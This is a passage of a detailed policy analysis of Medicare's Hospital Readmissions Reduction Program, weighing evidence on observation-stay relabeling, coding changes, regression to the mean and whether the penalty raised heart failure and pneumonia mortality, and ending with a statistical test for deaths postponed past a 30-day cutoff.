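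In a 2021 study in the *American Economic Review*, Gupta compared hospitals that faced larger and smaller penalties for the same condition, and attributed about two-thirds of the fall in readmissions to the penalty. He attributed roughly half of that response to better care and the rest to more selective admission of returning patients. On these figures, only about a third of the overall fall came from care that improved because of the penalty.

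Better care could mean clearer instructions at discharge, an earlier visit to a doctor or, as hospitals have tried more recently, virtual support at home. Gupta looked for such changes in doctors' bills, which could show more follow-up outside the hospital, and in published scores of how often hospitals followed recommended practices, such as prescribing a statin after a heart attack or giving discharge instructions to heart failure patients. The scores cover patients with any insurance, so they would understate an improvement limited to Medicare patients.

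More selective readmission is harder to judge. An emergency physician who sends home a patient with mild breathlessness may spare her an unnecessary stay and a hospital infection, but sending home a sicker patient could be dangerous. Both decisions would improve the hospital's readmission score equally. Gupta found lower mortality alongside the fall in readmissions, though other studies of the program disagree about its effect on deaths.

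A separate Medicare program could also explain any improvement in care. It began in October 2012, as the penalty did, and scores hospitals on deaths among some of the same patients. Gupta ran additional estimates that adjust for each hospital's performance under that program.

### Observation stays and the audits

Observation became more common as readmissions fell, which made many people suspect relabeling. Wright and colleagues tested this with 7.2 million Medicare hospitalizations from 2009 to 2014. They compared the share billed as observation for the three original target conditions with the share for other conditions that hospitals also treated mainly through admission. They fitted separate monthly trends for the periods before the law, between the law and the first penalties, and in the two years after penalties began.

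| Share of hospitalizations billed as observation | Before the law | Between law and penalties | After penalties began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target conditions | 2.15% | 2.79% | 3.95% |
| Other conditions | 4.16% | 4.57% | 5.83% |

Both shares rose by similar amounts. After penalties began, the trend for target conditions steepened by 0.02 percentage points a month more than the trend for other conditions (95 percent confidence interval 0.002 to 0.04). Over two years, this difference adds up to about half a percentage point. There was no significant difference in the period between the law and the penalties, and the results didn't depend on whether CMS had penalized the hospital.

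Wright and colleagues therefore think audits and changes in medicine are more likely causes of the increase in observation stays. Medicare extended its recovery audits to the whole country in 2009. The audit contractors look for short admissions, for any condition, that they think the hospital should have billed as observation. In fiscal 2013 they identified nearly $3.65 billion in overpayments, about seven times the $521 million in readmission penalties for fiscal 2022. Audits would explain why observation increased for both target and other conditions. But the study did not measure how many audits each hospital faced, so this explanation rests on the timing of the audits, the amount of money involved and the similar trends across conditions.

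The study's economic argument against relabeling is weaker. Wright and colleagues note that billing a stay as observation can cut its payment by more than 75 percent, while the average penalty in 2018 was only $217,000. But a hospital can relabel selectively. Relabeling can pay off only for a patient whose return counts against that hospital, and only while the hospital's ratio is above the median. For such a patient in the worked example, observation would cost the hospital about $6,000 of an $8,000 payment and could save it up to $40,000 in later penalties.

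The comparison may also miss some relabeling. A heart failure patient who returns with kidney trouble counts as a readmission, but this study puts her second stay in the comparison group. If the hospital keeps her under observation to avoid the penalty, the comparison group's observation share rises and hides part of the effect. The study also excluded 96 hospitals with unusually high observation use, where hospitals might have relabeled patients most aggressively.

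Even so, relabeling probably explains only a small part of the fall in readmissions. Suppose a fifth of the target hospitalizations were returns within 30 days and the entire half-point increase occurred among them. Then 2.5 percent of returns would have moved into observation. If a fifth of discharged patients return, this would lower the readmission rate by 0.5 points, whereas the rate fell by 3.7 points from 2007 to 2015.

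The evidence on chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) is less reassuring. CMS announced in August 2013 that it would add COPD to the program. From the period before that announcement to the period after penalties began, the observation share rose about 2 points more for COPD (from 8.4 to 11.9 percent) than for other conditions (from 5.3 to 6.6 percent). Wright and colleagues report no significant effect because they tested the difference in monthly trends, which was imprecise (0.04 points a month, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.10). Hospitals also switched to a new system of diagnosis codes in October 2015, during the penalty period, which could have affected either group.

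### Other hospitals and the day after the window

About a fifth of Medicare readmissions are to a hospital other than the one that discharged the patient. This share grew after the program began, which raised the suspicion that hospitals were discouraging their former patients from coming back. A hospital that sends a patient elsewhere does not avoid the penalty, and it loses the payment for the second stay. It would benefit only if some of the patients it discouraged were never admitted anywhere.

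Islam, Morshed and colleagues (2026), in *Robust policy evaluation from large-scale observational studies*, used California discharge records from 2010 to 2014 to test whether the penalty affected readmissions to other hospitals. They used matching, which pairs each exposed patient with a similar unexposed one. Several patients may be equally good matches, and the choice among them can change the conclusion, so they calculated the largest and smallest test results that any acceptable set of pairs could produce. They found no causal link.

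This finding replaces one from an earlier version, which the journal retracted because of an error in calculating the p-values. Matching also controls only for the patient characteristics that the researchers include. But the result is consistent with the incentive, since a readmission to another hospital counts toward the penalty as much as a readmission to the discharging hospital.

A hospital could gain more by delaying an admission until day 31, when it no longer counts toward the score. Wright and colleagues cite a study of heart failure patients that compared returns just before and just after the cutoff. Hospitals that had avoided the penalty used significantly more observation stays just before the cutoff. Patients' health is unlikely to change abruptly between day 30 and day 31, so this is more direct evidence that some hospitals responded to the window. Observation stays may have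 helped them avoid the penalty. But the finding concerns how hospitals classified stays and does not establish that they delayed admissions.

### Heavier coding and bad luck

Hospitals can also improve their ratios by recording more of their patients' illnesses. In the worked example, the hospital had 88 heart failure readmissions when CMS expected 80. If more complete records raise the expected number to 84, the ratio falls from 1.10 to about 1.05, and about half of the heart failure penalty disappears without any change in care. CMS bases the expected number on average national performance, so a hospital benefits only if it increases its recording of illnesses more than other hospitals do.

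A change in claims data also complicates comparisons of risk-adjusted readmission rates over many years. During the program's early years, CMS increased the number of diagnoses that a claim could list from 9 to 25. Patients then looked sicker on paper, so the same number of readmissions produced a lower risk-adjusted rate. Ody, Msall and colleagues (2019), in *Decreases In Readmissions Credited To Medicare's Program To Reduce Hospital Readmissions Have Been Overstated*, found that accounting for this change reduced the fall in risk-adjusted rates for target conditions by 48 percent. Wright and colleagues avoided the problem by using only the first nine diagnoses.

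Ody and colleagues also objected to the usual comparison with other conditions, because those conditions had lower readmission rates to begin with. In the figures from Zuckerman and colleagues, the rate for target conditions fell 3.7 points from 21.5 percent, while the rate for other conditions fell 2.2 points, from 15.3 to 13.1 percent. A difference-in-differences estimate would attribute the 1.5-point gap to the program. But the target rate started higher, so it had further to fall. If it had fallen by the same proportion as the other rate, it would have dropped 3.1 points, leaving only 0.6 points to attribute to the program.

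After adjusting for the coding change and the different starting rates, Ody and colleagues could not distinguish the fall in readmissions for target conditions from the falls in two comparison samples. They concluded that the program either had no effect or reduced readmissions about equally everywhere.

Chance can also make a hospital appear to have responded to its penalty. If a hospital treats 400 heart failure patients who each have a 20 percent risk of readmission, it will average 80 readmissions, and the number will typically vary by about 8, or 10 percent. With 25 patients, the minimum CMS requires for a score, the typical variation is 40 percent of the expected number. The hospital with 400 patients will record 88 or more readmissions about one time in six. If it is penalized after such a period, it will probably have about 80 in the next and appear to have improved. *Regression to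 the Mean in the Medicare Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program* (Joshi et al., 2019) attributes most of the improvement at initially penalized hospitals to this effect, known as regression to the mean.

Regression to the mean can't explain a fall in the national average, because hospitals that were lucky in the first period get worse while unlucky ones improve. It is a problem mainly for studies that compare hospitals with large and small penalties, such as Gupta's, because bad luck in the scoring period also produces a larger penalty. Gupta left out hospitals with fewer than 50 cases of a condition and used an instrument for the penalty. The instrument solves the problem only if it is unrelated to each hospital's luck during the scoring period.

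Gupta may disagree with Ody and colleagues less than their headline findings suggest. If hospitals reduced readmissions for all conditions, a comparison between conditions would miss the response, while a comparison between more and less heavily penalized hospitals could still find it. Gupta's estimate of two-thirds would then be plausible, but the case for it depends heavily on the instrument. The evidence that hospitals responded partly by admitting fewer returning patients seems stronger than the evidence for any exact split.

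### The program in fiscal 2027

CMS is penalizing 2,334 hospitals, or 80 percent, in fiscal 2027, up from 2,304, or 78 percent, a year earlier (Pifer Parduhn, *Medicare penalizes more hospitals for readmissions*, 2026). Before the final figures came out, CMS estimated that penalties would average 0.48 percent of payments at penalized hospitals (HFMA, *Fiscal Year 2027 Medicare Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System and Long-Term Care*, 2026).

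The share of penalized hospitals is high mostly because of the formula. About half of hospitals must exceed the median for each condition, and exceeding it for one condition is enough for a penalty. If results for different conditions were unrelated, a hospital with three scored conditions would have a 7 in 8 chance of exceeding at least one median. The share would stay high even if every hospital halved its readmissions, so the increase from 78 to 80 percent is not evidence that care got worse.

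The new penalties are the first to count patients in Medicare Advantage, the private insurance plans that now cover more than half of Medicare's members. CMS's earlier exclusion of these patients made some hospitals look worse than they were, according to a January 2026 study by Chopra, Hoffman and Ryan, described in the University of Michigan's *Missing Medicare data alters hospital penalties, U-M study finds*. Healthier people tend to choose private plans, so in areas where many of them did, the patients left in traditional Medicare were sicker in ways that CMS's adjustment didn't capture.

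The study covered more than 3,200 hospitals and estimated that the omission shifted nearly $300 million a year in penalties among them, more than half of the total. The omission also complicates research on the program, because comparing heavily and lightly penalized hospitals partly means comparing places where private plans differ in popularity. The share of members in private plans grew from 29 percent in 2012 to 54 percent.

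Private-plan patients now affect a hospital's readmission ratios, but CMS did not adopt its proposal to include payments for them when it calculates the cost of excess readmissions, according to the American Hospital Association. The shorter scoring period makes the results more current but removes a year of data. Adding private-plan patients nearly doubles the data, though Hoffman worries that their records may be incomplete.

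The planned addition of sepsis to the penalty will let researchers study again how hospitals respond. Hospitals will first receive two years of confidential reports with estimated penalties that CMS will not collect. The first report covers discharges from July 2024 through June 2026, all before CMS issued the final rule on July 31, 2026. The first sepsis penalties that CMS collects, in fiscal 2030, will depend on discharges from July 2026 through June 2028, so hospitals are already treating patients whose discharges will count. CMS estimates that sepsis could add up to $170 million a year to the penalties.

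The sepsis measure excludes patients discharged to hospice. Hospice may be the right choice for a dying patient, but it also removes someone at high risk of readmission from the score. If hospice discharges rise after July 2026, and rise more for sepsis than for similar infections outside the program, that would be a reason to check whether hospitals had changed which patients the measure counts.

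## Whether the readmission penalty raised mortality

If an emergency physician sends a returning heart failure patient home and the patient dies there, the death doesn't count against the hospital under HRRP. Researchers have argued since 2017 about whether the program made such deaths more common.

Researchers argue mostly about heart failure. Khera, Dharmarajan and colleagues (2018), in *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality During and After Hospitalization*, report the share of traditional Medicare patients who died within 30 days of leaving the hospital alive. Before adjustment for how sick the patients were, that share rose from 7.4 percent in 2006 to 9.2 percent in 2014 among heart failure patients and from 7.6 to 8.6 percent among pneumonia patients. It fell from 7.4 to 7.0 percent among heart attack patients. Researchers agree that the death rate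 for heart failure patients rose, but they disagree about whether the rise sped up after Congress enacted the program and, if so, why.

### A registry of heart failure patients

The most alarming figures come from *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program Implementation With Readmission and Mortality* (2018), published in *JAMA Cardiology*. The study used an American Heart Association registry to which hospitals volunteer records of their heart failure care. It followed 115,245 Medicare patients at 416 hospitals and adjusted for clinical details in the registry.

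| Share of heart failure patients (adjusted) | January 2006 to March 2010 | October 2012 to December 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Readmitted within 30 days | 20.0% | 18.4% |
| Died within 30 days | 7.2% | 8.6% |
| Readmitted within one year | 57.2% | 56.3% |
| Died within one year | 31.3% | 36.3% |

Five more deaths per 100 patients within a year would be a very large harm, but the same study's hazard ratio implies a smaller increase. The ratio for the year is 1.10, meaning that the death rate at any moment was 10 percent higher after the program than before. Applied to a starting mortality of 31.3 percent, that ratio gives about 34 percent, not 36.3. The two 30-day figures agree much better.

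MedPAC, which had recommended a readmission penalty in 2008, raised several objections. Before adjustment, one-year mortality rose 3.6 percentage points, from 34.5 to 38.1 percent. Adjustment increased the rise to 5 points, so it must have rated the later patients as healthier. Yet those patients were almost a year older on average, more had had a stroke, and fewer were discharged home.

The share of patients discharged to hospice also rose, from 2.5 to 4.6 percent. If two-thirds of these additional hospice patients died within 30 days and would otherwise have died in the hospital, where the study did not count deaths, they would account for the whole 1.4-point rise in 30-day mortality. When the researchers excluded hospice patients, the 30-day increase was no longer statistically significant. The one-year increase shrank but remained significant.

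MedPAC also found it unclear why a penalty for 30-day readmissions would affect one-year mortality more than 30-day mortality. This objection is weaker, because a patient harmed by poor care in the first month may die in the fifth. But sicker patients would also die at higher rates throughout the year, so the one-year figures fit either explanation.

### Two analyses of nearly the same claims

Two teams then examined almost all of traditional Medicare and reached opposite conclusions within three months of each other. Wadhera, Maddox and colleagues (2018), in *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality Among Medicare Beneficiaries*, studied 8.3 million hospitalizations. They divided April 2005 to March 2015 into four 30-month periods. Two came before the program was announced in 2010, one ran from the announcement to the first penalties, and one came after.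 They weighted the patients so that the four groups had similar recorded characteristics, then compared the average death rate in each period with the rate in the previous period.

| Change in deaths within 30 days of discharge, in percentage points | Between the two early periods | After the announcement | After penalties began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | +0.27 | +0.49 | +0.52 |
| Heart attack | +0.18 | −0.08 | +0.15 |
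| Pneumonia | +0.04 | +0.26 | +0.44 |

For heart failure, mortality rose by 0.22 percentage points more after the announcement than it had between the early periods, and by 0.25 percentage points more after penalties began. Both differences were statistically significant, as were those for pneumonia (0.22 and 0.40). For heart attack, the announcement coincided with a significant improvement.

IDSE's *CMS Incentivizes Bad Health Care* (2018) quotes Changyu Shen, one of the researchers, as saying that the program may have led to 10,000 additional deaths in five years, if it caused the increase. I get a similar number from the rates in the table. If heart failure mortality had kept rising by 0.27 percentage points per period, the rate would have been 0.22 points below the actual rate in the third period and 0.47 points below it in the fourth. For pneumonia, the gaps are 0.22 and 0.62 points.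 With a little under 800,000 stays for each condition in each period, these gaps amount to about 12,000 deaths.

Khera and colleagues instead calculated an adjusted death rate for each month from 2006 to 2014. They fitted a line to these rates and allowed its slope to change in April 2010, after the program was announced, and in October 2012, when the penalties began. For heart failure, mortality rose by 0.004 percentage points a month before the announcement, 0.010 between the announcement and the penalties, and 0.006 afterward. The changes in slope were not statistically significant for heart failure, heart attack or pneumonia. They concluded that there was no evidence that the program had increased mortality.

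#### Putting the heart failure results on one scale

The two results for heart failure are closer than these conclusions suggest. In Khera and colleagues' analysis, the mortality slope steepened by 0.006 points a month after the announcement. The added mortality therefore grew from zero to 0.18 points over 30 months, averaging about 0.09 points. The 95 percent confidence interval for the change in slope, −0.002 to 0.015, corresponds to an average change of −0.03 to 0.22 points. Wadhera and colleagues estimated an increase of 0.22 points, which is at the upper end of that range. Khera and colleagues found no harm, but their results don't rule out one that large.

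We can convert the rest of the comparison in the same way if we extend Khera and colleagues' first line back nine months to April 2005.

| Heart failure deaths within 30 days of discharge, in points | Wadhera and colleagues | Khera and colleagues, converted |
|---|---|---|
| Rise between the two early periods | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| Rise after the announcement | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| Rise after penalties began | 0.52 | 0.24 |
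| Extra rise after the announcement | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| Extra rise after penalties began | 0.25 | 0.12 |

In both columns the rise nearly doubles after the announcement and then hardly changes, but Wadhera and colleagues' figures are about twice as large throughout. This difference in size explains why only they found a significant effect. Khera and colleagues' estimate was no less precise, with a standard error for the announcement period of about 0.065 points after conversion, compared with roughly 0.085 for Wadhera and colleagues (calculated from the reported P value). However, Khera and colleagues assumed that random variation was unrelated from one month to the next, which may make their margin of error too narrow.

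The difference in size probably comes mostly from how the teams adjusted for illness. In Khera and colleagues' data, unadjusted mortality after heart failure rose by 1.8 points from 2006 to 2014. Adjusting for how sick patients were removed about two-thirds of that increase, leaving a rise of only about 0.6 points. Wadhera and colleagues' adjusted rates rose by almost 1.3 points over nearly the same years. The teams also selected stays differently, since Khera and colleagues counted 4 million heart failure stays in nine years and Wadhera and colleagues counted 3.2 million in ten.

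Neither adjustment is clearly better. If hospitals recorded more illnesses without treating sicker people, a model that relies on those records would underestimate any rise in mortality. If patients became sicker in ways that billing records miss, both teams would wrongly attribute some of the resulting deaths to the program.

#### What happened when penalties began

In Wadhera and colleagues' data, mortality rose by 0.52 points after the penalties began in October 2012, only 0.03 points more than the 0.49-point rise in the period immediately before. Khera and colleagues' converted figures also differ by 0.03. Wadhera and colleagues' estimate of 0.25 points for the penalty phase is larger because it compares the rise after October 2012 with the rise between the two periods before 2010, so it doesn't show that the first penalties made matters worse.

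Heart failure mortality did not visibly accelerate again when hospitals began to lose money. The program could still have raised mortality, because hospitals had known since 2010 that penalties were coming, and Khera and colleagues found that readmissions began to fall then. The case for harm therefore depends on what changed around 2010, when Medicare's audits of short hospital stays were also expanding.

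The case that the penalty raised mortality also depends on what would have happened without it. Fonarow (2017), an early argument that the program did harm, extended the trend from January 2008 to March 2010 and projected that 30-day mortality after heart failure would have fallen from 7.9 to 6.6 percent by 2014. Khera and colleagues used data starting two years earlier and found that mortality was already rising before the program. A more flexible version of their analysis dates the start of the rise to 2007. The two projections move in opposite directions, and only Fonarow's adjusted for the length of the hospital stay.

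#### Pneumonia

The two teams' results for pneumonia still disagree when expressed in the same units. Khera and colleagues found that the slope for deaths after discharge flattened by 0.005 points a month after the announcement (confidence interval for the change, −0.012 to 0.002). Over 30 months, this averages −0.08 points, with an upper limit of 0.03, far below the increase of 0.22 that Wadhera and colleagues found. The teams also disagree about the years before 2010, when one found a steady rise and the other found almost none.

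Wadhera and colleagues cite evidence that hospitals increasingly recorded severely ill pneumonia patients under sepsis or respiratory failure. This should have left the remaining pneumonia group healthier, which makes it less likely that deaths rose because patients were sicker. But it also means that the pneumonia groups before and after the announcement included different kinds of patients, and two reasonable ways of adjusting for illness could easily give different mortality trends.

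### Deaths after discharge and deaths after admission

Wadhera and colleagues also counted deaths within 45 days of admission, including those in the hospital. This measure did not increase significantly for any of the three conditions during the penalty phase. This could mean that deaths had only moved from the hospital to the weeks after discharge.

The results for heart failure don't fit that reading well. Deaths within 45 days of admission rose by 0.15 points between the early periods, 0.42 after the announcement and 0.32 after penalties began. The rise after the announcement exceeded the early rise by a statistically significant 0.27 points (P = .01). The rise after penalties began exceeded it by 0.17 points (P = .06), which corresponds to a 95 percent confidence interval of about −0.01 to 0.35. That interval includes both zero and the 0.25-point increase in deaths after discharge.

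Several explanations could produce more deaths after discharge. They make different predictions about other measures.

| Explanation | Deaths in the hospital | Deaths within 45 days of admission | Rise after discharge if hospice patients are excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals discharge dying patients earlier | Fall | Little change | Persists |
| More dying patients go to hospice | Fall | Little change | Disappears |
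| Hospitals admit sicker patients | Rise | Rise | Persists |
| Hospitals turn away patients who need readmission | Little change | Rise | Persists |

#### Earlier discharge and hospice

If earlier discharge or hospice moved deaths out of the hospital, deaths in the hospital should have fallen faster as deaths after discharge accelerated. In Khera and colleagues' data, in-hospital mortality for heart failure instead fell more slowly, by 0.014 points a month before the announcement and 0.002 points a month in the 30 months after it. This slowdown was statistically significant, as was a similar one for heart attack. The earlier pace of decline resumed once penalties began.

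A commentary published with that study, as corrected in *Error in Text* (2018), highlighted the slowdown. It pointed out that when hospitals save more frail patients, more frail patients go home, and some of them die there. After the announcement, that group grew more slowly, so mortality after discharge should have risen more slowly too, but it rose at least as fast as before.

Because of the slowdown, in-hospital mortality after the announcement averaged about 0.18 points higher than if the earlier trend had continued. Adding the 0.09 points for deaths after discharge gives 0.27, the same as Wadhera and colleagues' estimate for deaths within 45 days of admission, though the match may be partly luck. Khera and colleagues also tested in-hospital deaths and deaths within 30 days of discharge together, and found no significant change in trend for any condition.

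Length of stay also provides little evidence that heart failure patients were discharged earlier. Nationally, their average stay hardly changed from 2006 to 2014, although it fell from 5.4 to 4.8 days in the registry study. For pneumonia, however, stays became shorter and in-hospital deaths kept falling. Wadhera and colleagues found that pneumonia deaths within 45 days of admission rose 0.20 points less after the announcement than before, while deaths after discharge rose 0.22 points more. Much of the apparent harm for pneumonia could therefore be deaths that would previously have occurred in the hospital.

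Hospice use is also a poor explanation for the national increase. When Wadhera and colleagues excluded hospice patients, mortality after discharge for both heart failure and pneumonia fell before the program and rose after it began. Excluding hospice patients removes many people who were about to die, so growing hospice use would make mortality among the remaining patients appear to fall. The rise could still be artificial if hospice growth slowed around 2010, because that apparent decline would then have faded. In the registry study, the increase was no longer significant without hospice patients, but that study had far fewer patients and might have missed a small effect.

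#### Sicker admissions

The heart failure evidence fits better with the explanation that admitted patients became sicker on average. MedPAC found that first heart failure admissions per Medicare member fell by 14 percent between 2010 and 2016. Suppose 8 of every 100 discharged patients die within 30 days. If hospitals stop admitting the 14 mildest patients, who each have a 4 percent risk of death, the death rate among the other 86 is about 8.7 percent. Mortality rises by about 0.7 points, more than either team's estimate for the program, even though no patient's risk has changed.

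Risk adjustment should remove some of that increase. MedPAC also looked for signs of illness that don't depend on how hospitals code diagnoses. The share of heart failure patients who spent time in intensive care rose from 34.3 percent in 2010 to 35.8 percent in 2016, and the share who went home without further services fell from 46.5 to 42.6 percent. Both changes suggest that the patients were sicker, although hospitals can also change their use of intensive care or home services for other reasons.

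MedPAC counted deaths during the stay and the following 30 days, so a shift in deaths from the hospital to the weeks after discharge would not affect the count. By this measure, raw heart failure mortality rose from 2010 to 2016, but risk-adjusted mortality fell. Adjusted mortality also fell for the other target conditions, and MedPAC concluded that the program had no net adverse effect. But recording more diagnoses makes patients look sicker, which lowers adjusted mortality. A decline also doesn't rule out harm, since mortality might have fallen further without the penalty.

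Patients' wishes may have changed as well. Wadhera and colleagues mention that do-not-resuscitate orders became more common among heart failure patients in a sample of California hospitals. If more people with advanced disease declined treatment that would have prolonged their lives, every measure of mortality would have risen even if care had not worsened.

#### Patients whom nobody readmitted

Wadhera and colleagues found that the extra heart failure deaths occurred among patients who had not been readmitted. After the announcement, the extra rise was 0.26 points for deaths without a readmission, compared with 0.22 for all deaths. Harmful refusals to readmit patients would produce this pattern, but so would a change in patients' wishes, because people who choose hospice or decline treatment also tend to die without returning to the hospital.

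The number of avoided readmissions gives a rough check on the mortality estimates. In Khera and colleagues' data, heart failure readmissions averaged about 1.3 points below the earlier trend over the 30 months after the announcement. If avoided readmissions caused all of Wadhera and colleagues' 0.22-point increase in mortality, about one in six of them led to an additional death within 30 days. If only half of them came from turning patients away, as in Gupta's estimate for the program, the figure is one in three patients turned away. That seems too high for patients whom an emergency physician judged well enough to go home. Under the same assumption, Khera and colleagues' 0.09-point increase gives about one in seven, which is still high.

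The penalty could also have caused deaths without any hospital refusing a readmission. Wadhera and colleagues note that hospitals stood to lose up to 10 to 15 times as much for poor readmission results as for poor mortality results, so some may have moved staff and money away from care that prevents deaths. Penalties also fell more often on hospitals with many poor patients, which had less to spend on improvement. Some of the extra pneumonia deaths after penalties began (0.11 of the 0.40 points) were among patients whom hospitals had readmitted, and refusals alone can't explain those.

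### Hospitals under more and less pressure

National mortality trends reflect any effect of the penalty along with everything else that changed around 2010. If the penalty caused deaths, mortality should have risen more at hospitals that faced larger potential penalties. MedPAC compared changes in readmissions and deaths across hospitals and found a correlation of 0.066 for heart failure, meaning that hospitals that reduced readmissions more also tended to reduce deaths slightly more.

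This is weak evidence that the program was safe. The correlation accounts for less than half a percent of the variation in mortality changes among hospitals. A hospital whose patients became healthier would see both readmissions and mortality fall, which could hide a harmful effect of avoiding readmissions. And if a hospital diverted money from other care to lower readmissions but failed, its deaths could rise without its readmissions falling.

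In *Thirty-Day Postdischarge Mortality Among Black and White Patients 65 Years and Older*, Huckfeldt, Escarce and colleagues (2019) grouped hospitals by whether CMS penalized them in the first year. They projected each group's death rate from its trend between January 2007 and March 2010, using about 6.5 million discharges from 3,263 hospitals. During the penalty period, heart failure mortality among white patients was 0.67 percentage points above the projection (95 percent confidence interval 0.35 to 0.98). For patients of all races, the corresponding excess is about 0.47 points in Wadhera and colleagues' data and 0.2 points in Khera and colleagues' data.

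The excess among white patients was 0.71 points at penalized hospitals, which was statistically significant, and 0.55 points at other hospitals, which was not. The difference of 0.16 points has a margin of error of roughly 0.7 points either way, so these results don't show that only penalized hospitals did harm. Hospitals that escaped the first penalty also had reason to avoid the next one, so the comparison would understate any effect of the program as a whole.

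Their results by race provide another test. Heart failure readmissions fell by 1.55 points more among black patients than among white patients at the same hospitals, relative to projections. If avoiding readmissions caused deaths, mortality should have risen more among black patients. It rose 0.37 points less, but the confidence interval runs from 1.08 points less to 0.34 points more. One extra death for every six avoided readmissions would have raised mortality among black patients by about 0.26 points more than among white patients, which is just inside that interval. For pneumonia, neither group's mortality rose significantly above its projection, in contrast to Wadhera and colleagues' finding.

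#### Gupta's comparison

Gupta measured pressure more directly, by the size of the penalty a hospital could expect for each condition. Comparing hospitals this way removes influences that affected all of them equally, such as a national shift toward hospice. He found that the response to the penalty reduced heart attack mortality. This agrees with the improvement in heart attack deaths that Wadhera and colleagues saw after the announcement, and is better evidence of a causal effect than either team's national trends.

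In an earlier version of the paper, Gupta associated the program with a 5 percent decrease in readmissions and a 3 percent reduction in 30-day mortality. If the mortality reduction is relative to a death rate of about 8 percent, it equals roughly a quarter of a percentage point, about as large as the harm that Wadhera and colleagues estimated but in the opposite direction. In the published abstract, Gupta claims lower mortality only for heart attack, which does not directly address the concern about heart failure.

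The *Online Appendix* (2020) describes further limits. The study covers about 3,250 hospitals from July 2006 to June 2014 and includes only patients who left the hospital alive. It would therefore miss a change in deaths during the first stay, and it excludes people who were never admitted. When Gupta repeated some analyses with a 20 percent sample of Medicare patients, standard errors grew by 50 to 100 percent and some estimates, including those for mortality, were no longer significant, so the full data are needed to detect the main result.

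Comparing hospitals by expected penalty also misses any response that all of them shared. If every hospital began turning away more returning patients in 2010, whatever its own record, deaths would rise by the same amount everywhere and the comparison would show no effect. A national trend would include those deaths, but also deaths from every other cause that was increasing.

#### Later work

Studies since then have mostly repeated the earlier designs. The review *Hospital value-based payment programs and disparity in the United States* describes an analysis by de Lancer Julnes and Choi of 124,287 records of heart failure patients, which found that adjusted mortality increased significantly in the penalty phase. Patients from poorer areas were 5.8 to 7.1 percent more likely to die than those from richer areas. The increase agrees with the registry study, but it comes from a comparison over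 time, so the same doubts remain about whether sicker patients or other changes in those years caused it.

*Did the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program Reduce Readmissions?* (2021) tests the methods used in most earlier evaluations of readmissions and finds that they often lack internal validity, meaning they can't reliably separate the program's effect from other causes. It also introduces a *regression-kink design*, which here uses the bend in the payment formula at the threshold where the penalty starts to grow. If the penalty changes behavior, the relation between a hospital's earlier readmission ratio and its later results should bend at the same threshold.

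### What would settle the question

The evidence is clearest for heart attack. Its unadjusted readmission rate fell the most of the three original conditions, from 18.9 to 16.0 percent between 2006 and 2014, and none of the national studies linked the program to an increase in deaths after discharge. Fewer readmissions therefore don't necessarily mean more deaths. For heart failure, mortality after discharge began to rise before the program and probably rose somewhat faster after 2010. The estimates can't show whether the penalty or a sicker group of inpatients was responsible. The evidence of harm for pneumonia is weaker, because it depends on one team's adjustment and largely disappears when deaths are counted from admission.

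Another national trend study, however large, would not resolve the heart failure question. A better study would start with everyone in Medicare who had a heart failure diagnosis before 2010 and assign each person to the hospital that usually served their area. It would count all deaths in this group, including those of people never admitted to a hospital, so the death rate could not rise because hospitals admitted different patients or because deaths shifted from hospitals to homes or hospices. The researchers would compare areas by the penalty their hospitals could have expected, based on the hospitals' records before the announcement, with a separate estimate for each year.

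Medicare probably has enough patients to compare mortality at hospitals heavily and lightly exposed to the penalty. With 400,000 patients in each group both before and after the announcement, and a death rate near 8.5 percent, the difference-in-differences estimate would have a standard error of about 0.09 percentage points from chance variation among patients. Random differences among hospitals would increase it. If the penalty raised mortality by 0.25 points at heavily exposed hospitals and not at all at lightly exposed ones, the study could detect the difference. If lightly exposed hospitals had half as large an increase, the groups would differ by only 0.125 points, which the study could easily miss. Maryland, which CMS exempts from the penalty, could provide a comparison without that incentive, though its hospitals have had a different payment system throughout.

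## Testing for deaths delayed past a cutoff

Studies of the readmission penalty compare different years or different hospitals, which usually differ in more than the penalty. When a score has a fixed cutoff, researchers can compare days instead. A patient who is alive 30 days after surgery should face almost the same risk of death on day 31 as on day 30. If hospitals keep dying patients alive past the cutoff, deaths should dip just before it and jump just after.

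### How the test works

The test starts with the hazard on each day of follow-up,

h_t = d_t / n_t,

where n_t is the number of patients alive and under observation at the start of day t, and d_t is the number who die that day. The researcher fits a smooth curve to these hazards but leaves out a band of days around the cutoff, because hospitals may have moved the deaths in that band. The curve then supplies an expected hazard, ĥ_t, for each day left out. If the score counts deaths through day c, and the band covers a days up to the cutoff and b days after it, then

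missing deaths M = Σ (ĥ_t·n_t − d_t), summed over days c − a + 1 to c

excess deaths E = Σ (d_t − ĥ_t·n_t), summed over days c + 1 to c + b.

If hospitals only postpone deaths, and all the postponed deaths fall within the band, M and E will be positive and nearly equal.

Here is an invented example with a 30-day score and 10,000 patients alive at the start of day 26.

| Day | 26 | 27 | 28 | 29 | 30 | 31 | 32 | 33 | 34 | 35 |
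|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths expected from the curve | 20 | 20 | 20 | 19 | 19 | 19 | 19 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Deaths observed | 19 | 18 | 16 | 14 | 12 | 30 | 24 | 20 | 19 | 18 |

From day 26 through day 30, the curve predicts 98 deaths but 79 occur, so M = 19. In the next five days, it predicts 92 but 111 occur, so E = 19. If 302 patients had died before day 26, the hospitals would report 381 deaths within 30 days instead of 400, an improvement of about 5 percent.

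A count of 98 typically varies by about 10 through chance, so 19 missing deaths would be only suggestive. The sum M + E is 38 and typically varies by about 14, so looking for the dip and the jump together gives much stronger evidence than looking for either one alone.

Postponement adds 54 days of life in this example, about three for each of the 19 deaths. Under a true objective that counted only days alive, that would be a small improvement. The test can detect postponement but can't measure its harm, which is in how patients spend those days and what their families are not told.

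Other changes at a cutoff leave different patterns.

| What happens | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals postpone deaths by a few days | Dip | Brief jump of about the same size |
| Hospitals watch patients less closely once the score is final | No change | Lasting rise |
| Hospitals save patients, who then stay well | Fall | No jump |
| Many survivors' records end at the cutoff | No change | Higher death rate without more deaths |

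#### Fitting the curve

Death rates after surgery normally fall and then level off, sometimes close to day 30. Rutegård, Matthiessen and colleagues (2025), in *Estimation of the postoperative fatality window in colorectal cancer surgery*, followed 56,096 Swedish patients after planned operations. They modeled the hazard as

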